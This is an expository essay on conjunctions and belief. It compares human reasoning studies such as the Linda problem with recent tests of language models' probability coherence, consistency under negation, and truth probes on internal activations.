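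Random error has trouble explaining the results for O., the violinist. O. is more likely to own an umbrella than to give music lessons, so "O. is an expert mountaineer and owns an umbrella" is closer in probability to "O. is an expert mountaineer" than the music-lessons conjunction is. If the mistakes were random, people should rank the umbrella conjunction above "O. is an expert mountaineer" more often. Instead, they made this mistake much more often with the music-lessons conjunction. Random error could still explain some violations, but it doesn't seem to explain why the mistake was more common with music lessons.

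### Taking a conjunction apart

None of this suggests that people have difficulty inferring a conjunct from a conjunction. In studies of deduction, this is among the easiest inferences.

According to Martin Braine and David O'Brien's theory of mental logic, people reason with a small set of simple rules, one of which lets them infer A from "A and B". To test an earlier version, Braine, Brian Reiser and Barbara Rumain gave people problems about which letters were on an imaginary blackboard. Someone might read that there was an F and an L, then have to say whether there was an F. People made very few mistakes on problems that needed only one rule, and how hard they found longer problems could be roughly predicted from the rules needed to solve them.

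Lance Rips's *The Psychology of Proof* (1994) describes a computer model of how people construct proofs. When a conjunction enters working memory, the model adds each conjunct as a separate claim. It combines two claims into a conjunction only when a goal requires one, since otherwise it could keep combining claims forever. This fits the idea that people find it easier to split a belief into its parts than to combine two beliefs into one.

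On Braine and O'Brien's theory, by contrast, people infer a conjunct only when it answers a question or helps them make another inference. If Ann reads that the bridge is closed and the ferry is running, she would infer both conjuncts immediately on Rips's model, but on Braine and O'Brien's she might not infer that the bridge is closed until she plans her route. Both theories are versions of the inferential view, and on both the inference is so easy that we should rarely find she hasn't made it when she needs it.

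People also make logical inferences while reading, without being asked to. In 1990, Brooke Lea, O'Brien, Braine and two colleagues gave people short stories and asked whether the last sentence made sense, which they could tell only by drawing conclusions from earlier sentences. Readers did this easily and tended to think the stories had stated those conclusions outright. In 1995, Lea found that readers responded faster to a word related to a conclusion after a story that implied the conclusion than after a similar story that didn't. For example, a story might say that dinner will be fish or chicken and later that there is no chicken, and the word would be related to fish. This suggests that readers draw such conclusions as they read.

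Lea's experiment tested inferences from "or" and "if", so it is only indirect evidence about "and". Testing "and" in the same way would be difficult, because a sentence like "the bridge is closed and the ferry is running" already contains the words "the bridge is closed". A quick response might show only that the reader remembers the words. But it would be surprising if people who can draw conclusions from "or" and "if" while reading a story had trouble with "and".

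### When the inference is easy

The two sets of results are compatible because the tasks are different. In a deduction problem, the experimenter tells people to take the conjunction as true. If Linda is a bank teller and a feminist, then she is a bank teller, so people don't need to estimate how likely that is. The conditional probability P(A | A and B) is 1, however improbable A was to begin with.

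In the original task, participants judge how likely Linda is to be a bank teller and how likely she is to be a feminist bank teller. Nobody says that she is a feminist bank teller. The two questions can bring different considerations to mind. To avoid the fallacy, participants have to notice that the second probability can't be higher than the first, and let this override their impression of Linda.

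Interviews after the experiments suggest that participants had trouble overriding their intuitive answer. Most who compared the two statements directly noticed that one included the other, but those without statistical training didn't see why this mattered for probability. When Tversky and Kahneman showed students one argument based on inclusion and another based on Linda's resemblance to a feminist, 65% found the resemblance argument more convincing. One participant accepted the rule but said, "I thought you only asked for my opinion."

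If Ann accepts outright that the bridge is closed and the ferry is running, the conjunction fallacy gives us little reason to doubt that she will accept that the bridge is closed. We have more reason for doubt if she says only that the conjunction is 70% likely. She might say 60% when asked separately about the bridge, especially if she has a good explanation for why the two would happen together. Asking her for both figures together may help her avoid this mistake. In the health survey, the share of students who made it fell from 65% to 31% when they also had to estimate the percentage of men over 55 before estimating the conjunction.

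## Do language models answer compound questions in line with the parts?

Participants in the Linda experiments usually saw the conjunction and its conjuncts together. A tester can ask a language model each question in a separate conversation, so that the model never sees its other answers. If a model says yes to "The bridge is closed and the ferry is running" in one conversation and no to "The bridge is closed" in another, a tester who inferred the second answer from the first would be wrong.

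Models also make other mistakes with compound sentences, and it is easy to mix them up:

- A wrong answer about the world: the model says that the bridge is closed, but it is open.
- A wrong inference: the tester tells the model that the bridge is closed and the ferry is running, and the model denies that the bridge is closed.
- A mismatch between separate answers: the tester supplies no premises, and the model accepts the conjunction in one conversation but rejects a conjunct in another.

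Only a mismatch between a model's answers about a compound claim and about its parts bears directly on whether we can infer that a model accepts a part because it accepts the whole. If a model wrongly says the bridge is closed however we ask, its answers still match. A model could also infer conjuncts perfectly from conjunctions we supply and still give mismatched answers when we supply none, as people do in the Linda problem.

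Cheng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Empowering LLMs with Logical Reasoning*, similarly distinguish solving logic problems correctly from avoiding contradictions across questions. In one of their examples, Macaw, an older question-answering model, answered that a magpie is a bird and that a bird has wings, but also that a magpie does not have wings.

A model's accuracy on compound questions doesn't show whether its answers to them are consistent with its answers about the parts. *On the logical skills of large language models* (2025) tested the November 2024 version of Mistral Large on yes/no questions about set membership that contained one negation and a varying number of conjuncts. The model was right between 49% and 51% of the time, however many conjuncts there were, which is no better than guessing. To check for consistency, we would also need its answers about the individual conjuncts.

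### The probability of a claim and of its sub-claims

We can check for mismatches in probabilities with the law of total probability. For a conjunction, it says:

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(A and B|A) + P(not A) × P(A and B|not A)

The last term is 0, because the conjunction can't be true if A is false. In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) tested whether the answers of seven recent models obey this law. Some of the test items are claims that are true only if each of several sub-claims is true. The prompt reports what sources of varying reliability said about the sub-claims, but not which sub-claims are true. In separate conversations, Potash asked for the probability of the whole claim, of one sub-claim, of the whole claim supposing that the sub-claim is true, and of the whole claim supposing that it is false.

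Suppose a model gives the sub-claim a probability of 0.6, and gives the whole claim a probability of 0.7 if the sub-claim is true and 0 if it is false. It should then give the whole claim 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42. If it gives 0.55 when asked directly, its answers conflict. Potash measures the gap between the two figures in log-odds, where the log-odds of p is the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p). The gap here is about 0.52.

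The table gives the average gap over 90 items, which also include questions about faulty machines and unreliable sources. Potash worded some items in three ways to distinguish gaps that depend on the wording from gaps that persist. The two gap columns use different averages and different items, so we should compare models only within a column.

| Model | Average gap | Persistent gap | Is the persistent gap clearly above 0? | Reasoning tokens per answer |
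|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.08 | Yes | 400 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.00 | No | 500 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.27 | Yes | 16,900 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.21 | No | 7,200 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.28 | Yes | 4,400 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.11 | No | 6,700 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.35 | Yes | 1,100 |

The average gap is less than 2 percentage points for the two most coherent models. GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash have the same average gap for different reasons. GLM's answers mostly scatter around coherent values as the wording changes, so averaging several answers would help. Gemini's answers are often wrong in the same direction in every wording, so asking again doesn't correct them.

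All seven models did well on the questions about faulty machines and unreliable sources when the prompt stated every probability and they only had to calculate. But stating every probability didn't guarantee coherent answers about claims with several sub-claims, and DeepSeek's persistent gap was larger on items that stated every probability than on items that didn't. The average gaps were largest on these claims when the prompt described the evidence in words such as "usually", at 0.64 for Gemini and 0.80 for Haiku. A gap of 0.80 is roughly the difference between 50% and 69%. The wording alone doesn't explain this, since the same two models' gaps were only 0.075 and 0.110 on verbal problems about which of three faults a machine had.

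On the multi-part claims, Haiku and DeepSeek tended to give the whole a higher probability than their other answers implied, and Gemini tended to give it a lower one, so not all language models overrate conjunctions. Overrating in this sense is also milder than the conjunction fallacy. In the example above, 0.55 is too high for the whole claim but still below the 0.6 the model gave the sub-claim. As long as the whole's probability doesn't exceed the part's, a tester can infer from a high probability for the whole that the part will get a high one too.

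When a model's answers about the whole and the parts conflicted, which was more accurate varied by model. Potash could check this because every question had a correct answer. On the items with the largest gaps, Gemini's direct answer about the whole was usually further from the truth than the figure calculated from its other answers. For Haiku and DeepSeek, the direct answer was usually closer.

### Ten questions about the same item

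In *Beyond Calibration*, Li, He and Li (2026) asked ten linked questions about each of 160 items. For 100 of the items, the model reads a premise and a hypothesis and has to label their relation "entailment" if the hypothesis is definitely true given the premise, "contradiction" if it is definitely false, and "neutral" if it might be either. For the other 60, the model reads a passage from medical research and has to decide whether it supports answering a question with yes, no or maybe. Exactly one of the three labels applies to each item.

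For each label, Li and colleagues asked three questions, such as:

- Is it true that the label is neutral?
- Is it true that the label is not neutral?
- Is it true that the label is either entailment or contradiction?

The tenth question was about which label applies. The study is mainly about Jev, a model from the company TypeSafe that returns a probability instead of text. Li and colleagues compared it with Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight language model, with its reasoning turned off. They recorded both Qwen's first-token probabilities and the probabilities it wrote out as text.

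| Check | Jev | Qwen, first-token | Qwen, stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average distance from 1 of P(X) + P(not X) | 0.064 | 0.293 | 0.122 |
| Pairs with yes to both X and not X, out of 480 | 31 | 4 | 47 |
| Pairs with no to both, out of 480 | 1 | 196 | 10 |
| Average amount by which a label is more probable than a claim it entails | 0.013 | 0.033 | Not tested |
| Share of those checks with an excess above 0.05 | 8.4% | 14.5% | Not tested |

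The two ways of measuring Qwen's answers produce opposite errors on the same questions. By first-token probability, Qwen rejects both a statement and its negation in 41% of pairs. When it states its probabilities, it more often accepts both. If we had used only one method, we might have attributed its effects to the model.

Jev gives slightly different answers when asked the same question twice, and this alone could stop its probabilities for X and "not X" from adding up to 1. Li and colleagues therefore asked every question twice to estimate a repeat-noise floor, the violation we would expect from a coherent system whose answers vary as much as Jev's do. Suppose the first answers to X and "not X" are 0.60 and 0.45, and the second are 0.62 and 0.44. The sums, 1.05 and 1.06, differ by 0.01. The difference between two equally noisy sums typically varies by √2 times as much as either sum, so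 we divide by √2 and get about 0.007. The average over all the pairs, 0.013, is Jev's noise floor. Jev's actual violation, 0.064, is about five times as large, so repeat noise can't explain most of it. Qwen's first-token readout has a noise floor of 0.006 and a violation of 0.293.

The noise floor doesn't account for the effect of wording. "The label is not neutral" and "The label is either entailment or contradiction" mean the same thing here, yet Jev's probabilities for such pairs differ by 0.060 on average. That difference is nearly as large as Jev's negation violation, so some of the violation may be due to wording rather than logic.

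Much of Jev's error is systematic. Exactly one of the three labels applies, so their probabilities should add up to 1, but Jev's add up to 1.14 on average and exceed 1 for 159 of the 160 items. Jev thus tends to give any single label a slightly too high probability. Qwen's first-token probabilities for the three labels add up to only 0.71.

The check in the last two rows of the table comes closest to the step from whole to part. "The label is neutral" entails "The label is either neutral or entailment", just as a conjunction entails its conjunct, so the first should never be more probable than the second. The first was seldom much more probable, even for Qwen's first-token readout. But this check is easy to pass, because coherent answers would average 1/3 for a single label and 2/3 for a pair, so it would usually take a large error to reverse the order. Ann's conjunction might be nearly as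 probable as the claim that the bridge is closed, in which case a small error would reverse the order.

Jev's confidence in an answer is a useful sign of how consistent the answer is, but Qwen's is not. Jev's negation violation averaged 0.142 when its probability for a label was within 0.2 of 0.5, and 0.018 when that probability was at most 0.1 or at least 0.9. For Qwen's first-token readout, the figures were 0.296 and 0.272. Other models may do much better than Qwen. Li and colleagues cite an experiment in which GPT-5's probabilities for a claim and its negation added up to almost exactly 1.

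### Betting against a model's forecasts

*Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) uses betting to combine many such checks into one number. A Dutch book is a set of bets that makes a profit whatever happens. If we treat a model's probabilities as prices of bets, somebody can make a Dutch book against the model exactly when its probabilities are incoherent.

Andrews and Sarkar gave 15 models the last 60 daily returns of a stock and asked about the next day's return, with one question per conversation. In one case, a model gave these probabilities:

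- The stock falls, by no more than one standard deviation: 0.4000.
- It rises by less than one standard deviation, or doesn't move: 0.3833.
- One or the other happens: 0.8167.

The first two probabilities add up to only 0.7833, less than the 0.8167 given to the last. Someone who buys a third of a ticket on each of the first two events and sells a third of a ticket on the last makes (0.8167 − 0.7833)/3, or about 0.011, whatever the stock does. This profit also measures how far the probabilities are from being coherent, since moving each one by about 0.011 would make them coherent and moving them all by less would not.

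With 14 questions about each stock, the average guaranteed profit ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. GPT-OSS's forecasts were therefore very close to coherent on average, while a typical set of Mistral's needed at least one forecast to change by about 20 percentage points to become coherent. The more coherent models also tended to forecast more accurately, although accuracy varied much less.

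In a further study of GPT-OSS, Andrews and Sarkar found that the model became less coherent when they added conjunctions about two stocks, such as one stock falling sharply while the other rises. Adding questions can never lower the guaranteed profit, which measures incoherence, so they also compared sets with equal numbers of questions. In some sets, the conjunctions covered every way one of the single-stock events could happen, so their probabilities had to add up to the probability of that event. The profit was about 0.001 higher in these sets than in sets without this constraint, and about 0.002 higher in a similar comparison using two days instead of two stocks. These differences are small, but they show that the model's answers about wholes and parts don't fully constrain each other.

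GPT-OSS gave the same answer in all five repeats 95% of the time, so random variation explains little of the incoherence. Irrelevant remarks had a far larger effect. Incoherence rose sharply, in the worst cases about tenfold, when the user added a gut feeling that the probability was around 70% or just said they felt optimistic. It nearly disappeared when all 14 questions were in the same prompt. Li and colleagues also put their ten questions in one request, but this did not reduce Jev's incoherence.

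An earlier paper, *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models* (Zhu and Griffiths, 2024), reported that models' judgments often departed from the laws of probability in the same systematic ways as people's. When models judged the same event repeatedly, their answers varied most for events of middling probability, as people's do. Lukas Fluri, Daniel Paleka and Florian Tramèr proposed using logical consistency to test models on questions whose answers nobody knows yet. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024), by Paleka and colleagues, turned this into a betting measure in which a set of forecasts fails if a trader could guarantee a profit of 0.01 or more. Its stakes and market rules differ from those of Andrews and Sarkar, so we can't compare the profits directly. The newer studies add a way to tell steady incoherence from noise, and show that incoherence has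 become hard to find in the best models' answers to simple questions.

### Yes-or-no answers

Testers often ask models for a yes or no rather than a probability. Gu and Chen (2026), in *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models*, wrote 350 families of questions, each made up of a base question and four reformulations. In one base question, the model is told that if it is raining, the ground is wet. It is also told that it is raining, and is asked whether the ground is wet. One reformulation replaces the conditional with its contrapositive, "If the ground is not wet, then it is not raining". Other reformulations add negations or change the wording without changing the logic.

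A family counts as consistent only if the model gets all five questions right. With reasoning off, GPT-5.4-mini answered 98.9% of the base questions correctly but was consistent on only 60.3% of families. The larger GPT-5.4 had the same score on the base questions and was consistent on 86.6% of families. The consistency rates for Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash were 86.9% and 89.4%, and OpenAI's o4-mini, which always reasons before it answers, reached 96.9%.

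These rates look worse than rates for single questions would. A model that got each question right 90% of the time, independently, would be consistent on only 59% of families (0.9⁵). Many of the questions also supply their premises, so a wrong answer may be a wrong inference rather than a conflict between two claims the model accepts.

GPT-5.4-mini did worst on contrapositives, where it got both the base question and the reformulation right 72.4% of the time. GPT-5.4 without reasoning did worst on nested negation, where it was consistent in 50% of question families, followed by conditional fallacies (84%) and basic propositional logic (86%). But GPT-5.4 got every question right in the 50 families based on De Morgan's laws, which turn "not (A or B)" into "not A and not B". People find such sentences confusing, so models don't always do badly where people do.

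The nested-negation result partly reflects an ambiguity in English. One question in that category was "Is it NOT the case that it is NOT true that cats are mammals?" Gu and Chen count "yes" as correct, since the two negations cancel. But "Is it not the case that…?" often means "Surely it is the case that…?", which would make "no" the right answer. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) therefore also uses forms such as "Is it true that…?" and "Is it false that…?", which put less pressure on a model to agree.

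Models also often overlook a "not" in a question. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) asked eight models questions such as "What is the capital of Spain?", then repeated each question with "not" in it. When a model had answered the original question correctly, it gave the same answer to the negated one between 37% and 71% of the time. GPT-5.6 Luna did so 52% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 about 40%.

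When a model answers "Madrid" to both questions, the "not" probably had too little effect on the answer. The alternative is that the model accepts both that Madrid is the capital of Spain and that it isn't. But models repeated their original answer more often when they were more confident in it, and it would be strange if being surer that Madrid is the capital made a model accept the opposite more. Similarly, a yes to a compound question is evidence about the parts only if the connective affected the answer.

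In *Language models are not naysayers* (2023), larger models were less sensitive to negation than smaller ones, and the smallest version of GPT-neo, with 125 million parameters, did best on one test. Yoon and colleagues found the opposite trend in Google's Gemma 3. The version with 4 billion parameters changed its answer in 39% of cases, the 12-billion version in 47% and the 27-billion version in 63%. We can therefore no longer assume that larger models are worse at negation, although the tests differ, so this doesn't prove that the earlier trend has reversed.

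*Logical Consistency of Large Language Models in Fact-Checking* (Ghosh, Hasan and colleagues, 2024) gives the most direct conditions for "and" and "or". A consistent model should accept "not A" exactly when it rejects A, accept "A and B" exactly when it accepts both parts, and accept "A or B" exactly when it accepts at least one part. The models tested often broke these conditions. Llama2-7B, for example, accepted an "and" claim while rejecting one of its parts.

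Some of these conditions are too strict for an uncertain model. If it says yes only when its credence is above 0.5, it could accept that Nicholas is in Paris or Toulouse but say no to each city. Like Gina, it could also accept each of two independent claims without accepting their conjunction. But coherent credences would never lead it to accept a conjunction and reject a conjunct, as Llama2-7B did, so uncertainty alone cannot explain that model's answers.

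### Moore's paradox as a test

A listener has to attend to both halves of "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is" to notice that anything is wrong. Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Assertion and Belief*, gave 12 models sentences of this form on 200 subjects. They asked whether a speaker called Robin, who had sincerely said one of them, made sense. For comparison, they used ordinary sentences such as "It is raining, but that's okay" and contradictions such as "It is raining, but it isn't".

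Taken together, the models accepted the ordinary sentences most often, then the Moorean sentences, then the contradictions. People rank them in the same order. Rewording the second half or inserting other material between the halves didn't make the models accept the Moorean sentences more often, so they weren't just reacting to a familiar string of words. The situation also affected their answers. With reasoning off, acceptance of the Moorean sentences rose by an average of 40 percentage points when Robin was only reading the first half aloud from a worksheet, compared with 15 points for the ordinary sentences.

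These results suggest that models treat someone who asserts a conjunction as committed to each half. They don't show that a model's own answers about compound claims and their parts agree, because every question is about Robin. Models may also have learned about Moore's paradox from philosophy texts. Claude Haiku 5.5 and the Qwen models mentioned Moore by name in more than 89% of their written reasoning.

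Zheng and colleagues then looked for inconsistencies between the models' separate answers. They described Robin, whose evidence shows that a claim is true but who believes it is false, and asked what she could say. The models answered that she would deny the claim, which ruled out her saying the Moorean sentence. But when asked what state a speaker of that sentence might be in, the models included Robin's state. A model can therefore have learned the rule about Moorean sentences without applying it consistently.

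### Linda again

The Linda problem was published in 1983, so a model may have learned the right answer along with the question. Several papers therefore changed the problem's surface details. *A Peek into Token Bias* (2024) replaces Linda with Bob, an environmentalist. One option is that he works for a renewable energy company, and the other adds that he belongs to a local environmental group. Such changes shouldn't affect a model that has learned the rule about conjunctions. They did affect the answers, which the paper takes as a sign that models are not yet genuine reasoners. However, the Bob version also lists the conjunction first and asks which option is more "possible" instead of "probable", so the new story may not be the only cause of a difference in the answers.

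*Meaningless is better* (2024) replaces the suggestive words in problems like the Linda problem with meaningless ones and reports that models then reason better. This fits Tversky and Kahneman's finding that people seldom judged the conjunction more likely than one of its parts when they knew only Linda's age. In both cases, the problem contains less description for the conjunction to match.

A model can also rely too much on the famous answer. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) adds to Linda's description that she is active in the feminist movement, then asks whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or active in that movement. The description states the answer, and neither option is a conjunction. The paper nevertheless presents the solution by OpenAI's o1 as an example of "reasoning delirium", its term for one of several ways a familiar puzzle can distort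 a model's answer to an altered one.

All these versions put both options in one prompt, so they test whether a model can compare a whole with its part. A model that passes could still give mismatched probabilities when asked about the whole and the part in separate conversations.

### Does reasoning first help?

Many recent models can write out their reasoning before they answer, and testers can often set how much they write. In Potash's experiment, the two most coherent models wrote the least reasoning, as the last column of the table shows. That comparison is weak, because the models differ in other ways and didn't all run at the same effort setting. A comparison within the same model is more informative. When it answered the same question in different wordings, it was no more coherent in the wordings where it reasoned for longer.

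Reasoning made a large difference in Gu and Chen's tests, though not always for the better. With reasoning set to high, GPT-5.4-mini's family consistency rose from 60.3% to 85.4%. Telling it to think step by step without changing the setting raised the rate by only 1.4 percentage points. Zheng and colleagues found that, with reasoning on, models accepted Moorean sentences less often but more often gave mismatched answers about what Robin could say and what her words revealed.

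GPT-5.4 was consistent on 86.6% of families both with and without reasoning, but its results changed greatly on two kinds of question. With reasoning, its consistency rose from 50% to 94% on nested negation and fell from 92% to 20% on questions about "all" and "some". The fall happened because it answered "Cannot be determined" to 119 of the 250 "all" and "some" questions, and was wrong each time. Gu and Chen's measure treats these answers the same as contradictions. The difference matters here, because a model that accepts a conjunction and then answers "Cannot be determined" about a conjunct has withheld judgment on that part, not denied it.

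## What do a model's internal representations show about compound claims?

A model might accept "The bridge is closed and the ferry is running", answer "Cannot be determined" when asked about the bridge alone, and still represent internally that the bridge is closed. Anyone with a copy of an open-weight model can record every number it computes while processing a sentence, whereas we can't examine Ann's brain for stored sentences. Researchers use truth probes to look for differences in those numbers between true and false sentences.

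### Training a truth probe

At each of its layers, a language model computes a list of numbers, called an activation, for every token in a text. An activation can depend on earlier tokens but not later ones, so researchers usually record it at the end of a sentence, where it can depend on every word. In Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, each activation contains 4,096 numbers.

To train a probe, researchers take these steps:

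1. They collect statements whose truth isn't in dispute, such as "The city of Paris is in France", and label each one true or false.
2. They run each statement through the model and record its final activation at one layer.
3. They fit a weight for each number in the activation, so that the weighted sum is high for true statements and low for false ones.
4. They test the probe on other statements.

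If h is the activation, μ is the average activation in the training set and w is the list of weights, a typical probe's output is:

σ(w · (h − μ)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ turns the weighted sum into a number between 0 and 1. Researchers call w a truth direction because moving an activation along it raises the probe's output.

A probe output of 0.9 means that the activation looks much more like those of the true training statements than those of the false ones. This is not necessarily the model's credence, because the researchers chose the labels used to train the probe. If every true statement in the training set is also widely believed, the probe may be detecting whether a statement is widely believed rather than whether it is true.

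Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, checked that their probes weren't creating the pattern themselves. They scored probes by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen true statement gets a higher output than a randomly chosen false one (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect). On Llama-3.1-8B, four kinds of probe all scored 1. When the team replaced the model's weights with random numbers, the scores fell to between 0.50 and 0.58.

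### The trouble with "not"

In 2022, Collin Burns and colleagues trained probes without labels. They gave the model an affirmation and a denial of each claim and looked for a direction along which the probe's two outputs added up to 1 without both being 0.5. In 2023, Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes with labels. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), Herrmann and Levinstein describe testing both kinds of probe on negated sentences, where both did poorly. On one set of common facts, the accuracy of Azaria and Mitchell's probes fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60% when the sentences were negated.

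Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found directions in models' internal representations that separate true from false statements across topics and sentence structures, but the best direction for "is in" sentences about cities differed from the best one for "is not in" sentences. In 2024, Lennart Bürger and colleagues proposed that models use two directions. One separates true from false sentences whether or not they are negated, and the other separates them in the opposite order when the sentence contains "not".

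Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) show in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* that what a model's internal representations reveal about compound claims depends on the layer. They trained probes on sentences like "The city of Paris is in France" and tested them on sentences like "The city of Paris is not in Australia". In layers 4 to 10 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the AUROC was close to 0, so the probes ranked nearly every false negated sentence above the true ones. That would happen if the probes were detecting whether the city and the country go together, because the negated sentence is true when they don't.

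By the middle layers, the same kind of probe handled negation well. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had studied, the two directions mattered about equally. Poulis and colleagues therefore think the pair of directions reflects a stage in the model's processing rather than a general feature of how models represent truth.

Bao and colleagues suspected the problem lay more in the models than in the probes. They trained probes on affirmative statements about six topics, including animals, chemical symbols and inventors, and tested them on the negated versions.

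| Model | Topics, out of six, with an AUROC above 0.5 on negated statements |
|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, with or without chat training | 0 |
| Llama-2-13B, with or without chat training | 4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, with or without instruction training | 4 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 5 |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 6 |

The same simple methods failed on the weakest model and worked on the strongest, which supports their view. But they probed only one layer of each model, layer 12 or 13 for the two versions of Llama-3.1-8B. The direction that reverses under negation is still strong at about that depth, so a probe at a later layer might have succeeded on the other two topics.

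### "And", "or" and "exactly two"

Bao and colleagues trained probes on all their simple statements, affirmative and negated, and tested them on statements joined by "and" or "or". On Llama-3.1-8B, every probe beat chance on every topic, although the probes did noticeably worse on "or" statements in three of the six topics. Scores tended to be higher for more capable Llama models. Probes on Mistral-7B, which is from another company, also beat chance.

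A probe can score well above chance here while ignoring half of each sentence. Suppose it detects only whether the second conjunct is true. It gives every true conjunction a high score, since the second conjunct of each is true. If the false conjunctions are split equally between those with only the first part false, only the second part false, and both parts false, the probe scores two thirds of them below the true conjunctions and the rest the same as the true ones. Its AUROC is then 2/3 + 1/2 × 1/3, or about 0.83. The training statements also covered all the facts in the compounds. The test therefore shows that a direction carries over to a new kind of sentence, but not whether it carries over to new facts.

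Other experiments suggest that compound claims need more processing than simple ones. In *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (2025), probes trained on simple statements in Llama-3.1-8B were most accurate at layer 14 when tested on simple statements, and at layer 16 when tested on a mix of compounds and more varied facts. In Gemma-2-9B, a probe designed to handle negation performed consistently from layer 21 onward, while an ordinary probe was erratic.

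Poulis and colleagues also found that probes trained on single facts about cities did well on conjunctions of two such facts, but much worse on sentences such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund". That sentence is equivalent to a disjunction of ten conjunctions, each placing two of the cities in Germany and the other three elsewhere. A probe trained on sentences of this kind scored 0.82, so the model carried some information about their truth. But a probe trained on the two-city version scored only 0.57 on the five-city version. A truth direction that works for conjunctions may therefore fail on a more complicated compound built from the same kind of fact.

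### Changing the part to see whether the whole changes

A probe that correctly classifies "A and B" shows that the model's activations differ between true and false conjunctions. It doesn't show that the model builds its verdict on the whole from separate verdicts on A and B, as the compositional view holds. Herrmann and Levinstein suggest that a model might judge A, then B, and then combine the two verdicts, and they note that Marks and Tegmark's probes worked better at later layers for more complex sentences. This fits the compositional view, but longer sentences might need more layers even if the model doesn't judge their parts separately.

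A better test is to change the model's verdict on A and see what happens to its verdict on the compound. The activation at the end of the first conjunct is a good place to intervene, because the second conjunct can't have influenced it. An experimenter could move that activation from the "true" side of the truth direction to the "false" side and leave everything else alone. If the model combines verdicts on the parts, the effect should depend on the connective and on B:

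| Compound | If B is true | If B is false |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | Verdict changes from true to false | Verdict stays false |
| A or B | Verdict stays true | Verdict changes from true to false |
| If A, then B (material conditional) | Verdict stays true | Verdict changes from false to true |

If the intervention simply damaged the model's processing, we wouldn't expect this pattern.

In *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026) ran a test close to this one on four models with roughly 8 to 14 billion parameters. One prompt states that A is true, B is false, and C is "not A or not B", then asks for the value of C, which is true. A second prompt makes B true, so C is false. The researchers copied activations from the first prompt into the model's run on the second and measured how far its answer moved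 towards "true".

In the early layers, the activations that mattered most were at the words giving the truth values. In the middle layers, they were at the end of the logical expression, and in the late layers, at the end of the question. So information seems to pass from the parts to the compound to the answer, much as the compositional view predicts.

However, copying an activation at the word "false" in the first layers is almost the same as changing the word in the prompt, so we would expect the answer to change. The later effects are more informative, but an activation at the end of the expression might hold B's value or the value of the whole expression. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) sets out hypotheses of both kinds for GPT2-small, an early model from OpenAI, on a similar task.

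We could tell these hypotheses apart by copying an activation from one prompt about "A and B" to another. Only A is true in the first prompt and only B is true in the second, so the conjunction is false in both. If the activation holds A's truth value, copying it should give the model two true conjuncts and change its verdict to "true". If it holds the conjunction's truth value, the verdict should stay "false".

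Chen and colleagues also studied only items that a model answered correctly in both versions. With the facts stated first, that was 75% of the items for Qwen3-8B and 35% for Mistral-7B. We don't know whether the models use the same process when they make mistakes. *A Implies B* (2024), an earlier study of such problems, flipped the truth values behind an "or". It found that certain components influenced the answer by which parts of the prompt they attended to, rather than by the content they copied.

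In both studies the prompt declares A true or false, so the model doesn't have to judge A from its training, as it could with "Paris is in France". Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, used ordinary sentences and moved activations along the truth direction itself. One prompt describes a picture as showing four children playing in some water, then claims that the children are wet. Moving the activation for the first sentence produced results suggesting that its position along the truth direction partly determines where the model places the second. But this tests an inference from one sentence to another, not a compound claim.

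The missing experiment would combine the two methods by altering a model's verdict on a fact it learned in training, when that fact appears in a conjunction, and checking the result against the table. Even a positive result wouldn't show that the parts fully determine the whole, because Gina and Hugo agreed in their credences for each conjunct but differed in their credences for the conjunction.

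### Four conditions for a belief

Suppose a probe finds a state that distinguishes true claims from false ones. Herrmann and Levinstein propose four conditions for treating such a state as a belief, all of which a state can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

- **Accuracy:** the state is mostly right about matters on which we would expect the model to have true beliefs.
- **Coherence:** its verdicts on related claims fit together, and the same method of reading it works on compounds as well as simple sentences.
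- **Uniformity:** one way of reading the state works across subjects, such as cities and numbers.
- **Use:** the model relies on the state, in the way one relies on a belief, to decide what to write.

No single condition is enough. Azaria and Mitchell trained their probes for accuracy alone, and the probes failed on negation. Burns and colleagues relied on a form of coherence, but "is believed by most Westerners" can be just as coherent as "is true". Uniformity would let us read a model's beliefs on questions whose answers we don't know, and there is some evidence of it. When Bao and colleagues used a probe trained on simple statements to filter a model's answers to trivia questions, the filter kept 80% of the answers and raised accuracy from 55% to 64%. But Poulis and colleagues found that adding "Is the following correct?" to a prompt greatly changed the truth direction, so a probe trained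 on bare statements may misread the model's activations when a tester asks it a question.

Whether a model uses what it represents matters most for explaining the mismatched answers that testers observe. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) compares six base models, trained only to predict text, with versions trained further to become assistants. Probes could tell true negated statements from false ones almost perfectly in every model, but the answers of several base models didn't reflect the difference. The further training largely fixed this, but when the models judged whether a person or an AI had written a text, it made their answers less sensitive to the difference on average.

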